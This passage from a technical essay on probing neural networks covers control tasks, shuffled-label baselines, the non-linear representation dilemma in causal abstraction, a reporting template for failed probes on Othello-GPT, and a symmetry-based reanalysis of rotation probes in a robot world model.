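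This is why comparing the trained network with an untrained one was useful. Both networks' vectors may determine the board completely, but small nonlinear probes could recover the board only from the trained network's vectors.

The definition leaves open which family V to use. A natural choice is the family of functions the rest of the network can compute, but nobody knows how to write that family down. Estimates from a finite sample also have errors. Xu and colleagues show that these errors shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and grow with the richness of the family.

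### When a success reflects the probe

Someone worried about missing a representation could keep trying stronger probes and new labels until something works. This leads to the opposite error.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for probes that learn a task themselves instead of relying on what the model encodes. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might get the tag for a past-tense verb, and would keep it in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which tag.

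| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on part-of-speech tagging and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless task. Its success at tagging is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer widened the gap between its scores on the two tasks considerably and barely reduced its tagging accuracy.

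An Othello version could give D4 a random label for each combination of the last two moves. A probe that learned these labels well could also memorize a lot about real boards.

A control task's score depends partly on how easily the vectors reveal the identity of the word, so low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially for all three probing methods. An untrained network is therefore a useful second baseline, and a predictor given only the input is a third. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used an input-only baseline for language models playing simple games. Given the payoffs and the history, the baseline predicted the opponent's strategy about as well as the probe did, so that result doesn't suggest that the model had computed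 anything. But the baseline stayed at chance on the game's equilibrium, which the probe could partly read, and this does suggest that the model had computed something.

Trying new labels carries a different risk from using a stronger probe, because one of many labelings may pass by chance. A linear probe on 512 numbers can fit any labels perfectly on up to 512 positions if the positions' activation vectors are linearly independent, so accuracy on the training data is uninformative at that size. Testing on held-out games fixes this for a single labeling. But if a researcher runs independent tests of 20 worthless labelings at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

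Luck of that sort produces scores slightly above chance, not 99.6%. A more serious danger at high scores is that the labels were defined to fit the model's activations. Suppose we pick any direction w and call a disc "type A" if w·x is positive. A linear probe will predict this label perfectly, but the label may have nothing to do with the board. Converting it to the disc's color would require a rule as complicated as the original problem. The relative labels are convincing largely because converting "mine" to "black" requires only knowing whose turn it is, which is the same for all 64 squares.

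*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) guards against chance successes by comparing each probe with others trained on shuffled labels. It counts a success only if the real probes beat the shuffled ones by at least five percentage points on average and the difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Fixing the list of labelings before looking at the test data protects against the remaining risk, which is trying labelings until one works, or at least lets readers see which ones were tried.

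### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions can help detect a probe that merely computes the label for itself, but only if the method of intervening is simple. With a simple method, such a probe should give no control over the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher learns an alignment map, a reversible and usually linear function that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers, and assigns some of those numbers to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the assigned numbers from one run into the other, reverses the map and lets the network continue. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change just as the algorithm's output would if the variable's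 value were swapped in the same way.

They proved that without a limit on the map, this test can always succeed. For any algorithm and any network, a perfect alignment exists under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and lists of moves are
- no two inputs give the same activations at any layer
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched in order to the network's layers
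- the network solves the task

The second assumption made mutual information useless above. If the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can look up the input and rearrange the vector to produce the desired output.

In practice, even the last assumption was unnecessary. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Using a nonlinear map, they perfectly aligned a simple algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only on the fully trained model.

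The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and the proof amounts to extreme overfitting. The learned map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so new data can expose some of these false successes. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map may be. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

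This undermines the 2022 edits less than it may seem, even though they also went through a nonlinear probe. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's *outputs* come out right, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probes only to name the contents of squares, without using the predicted moves. So when the predicted moves matched the edited board, the probe's training could not have caused the match. The later edits along a single direction leave even less room for the method itself to produce the result.

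### A reporting procedure

A report of a failed probe should make clear which of the four claims it supports. Such a report for the linear color probes of 2022 would read as follows.

| What to report | Linear color probes on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Labels, and how the researchers chose them | Empty, black, white; the ordinary description of a board |
| Other labels tried | None |
| Probe | One weighted sum per label and square |
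| Layers and positions | All eight layers, at the latest move |
| Data | Random and championship games; 80% of examples for training, apparently split by position and not by game |
| Best result | 20.4% error |
| Baselines | 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network; 26.6% for perfect occupancy and guessed colors |
| Positive control | Occupancy, which can't reveal a label that reverses |
| Stronger probe | 1.7% error |
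| Intervention | Edits through the stronger probe change the moves correctly |
| Claim supported | Linear probes read color poorly from these vectors |

The row for other labels is the one that mattered. Its entry is "None," so the phrase "does not have a simple linear form" goes a step beyond the data.

Asking the same questions of the successful 2023 probes gives little reason to doubt them. Nanda and colleagues got the idea for the labels by studying a neuron, not by searching for the labels with the best probe scores. They used 512 games to decide when to stop training and a separate 1,000 to measure accuracy, and they confirmed the probe directions by editing the model's activations along them.

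### Does a robot's world model lack rotation?

*LeWorldModel* (2026) draws a conclusion about absence from probe results. It presents LeWM, a network that encodes the scene in a video of a simulated environment as a vector of 192 numbers and learns to predict how that vector will change after an action. In one environment, a robot arm moves a cube. The researchers trained linear and nonlinear probes to read physical quantities from LeWM and two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for two of the three models.

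| Quantity | LeWM, linear | LeWM, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube yaw | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Gripper yaw | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |

Yaw is the angle of rotation about the vertical axis. All three models did badly on the cube's orientation, and the paper suggests that fine rotational information "remains difficult to encode in compact latent spaces" whatever the training method.

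This null result is stronger than the one in Othello in one respect, because the nonlinear probes failed too. The probes also succeeded on a positive control, the cube's position. The yaw label may be a problem because it jumps from 180° to −180° when the cube has hardly turned, but that alone would not explain the scores. If a vector stored the sine and cosine of an evenly distributed yaw, a linear probe could still reach a correlation of 0.78, and a nonlinear one could do much better.

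The cube's symmetry is a more likely explanation. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a picture reveals its yaw only up to a multiple of 90°. If the yaws are evenly distributed, their variance is 360²/12, and the part that a picture reveals has a variance of 90²/12, one-sixteenth as much. The highest possible correlation is the square root of that fraction, 0.25, even for a network that records the cube's visible orientation perfectly. DINO-WM's 0.304 is above this limit, so the assumptions can't hold exactly. Perhaps the yaws are unevenly distributed, or the arm's pose helps reveal them. Still, if the limit is anywhere near 0.25, a score of 0.164 is weak evidence of what LeWM does or doesn't encode. The study also tried labeling orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, but this has the same symmetry problem and a second one, because reversing all four signs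 describes the same rotation.

The gripper's yaw is a fairer test. A probe can read it well from DINO-WM's vectors, so the label is readable in principle, and LeWM's low score points to a real difference between the models. This result supports the second claim, for these probes.

Evidence from other environments counts against the general conclusion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed LeWM and two other world models on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They labeled angles by sine and cosine, which removes the jump where an angle wraps around, and split the data by whole episodes. In most conditions, the error for positions and angles was 0% to 7% of that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Compact vectors can evidently hold rotation, at least for simple objects whose angle is clearly visible.

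For the cube, better labels would be the sine and cosine of four times the yaw, which don't change when the cube makes a quarter turn. If nonlinear probes still failed on LeWM with these labels but succeeded on a model trained to output the cube's orientation, there would be much stronger evidence that LeWM doesn't encode the orientation.
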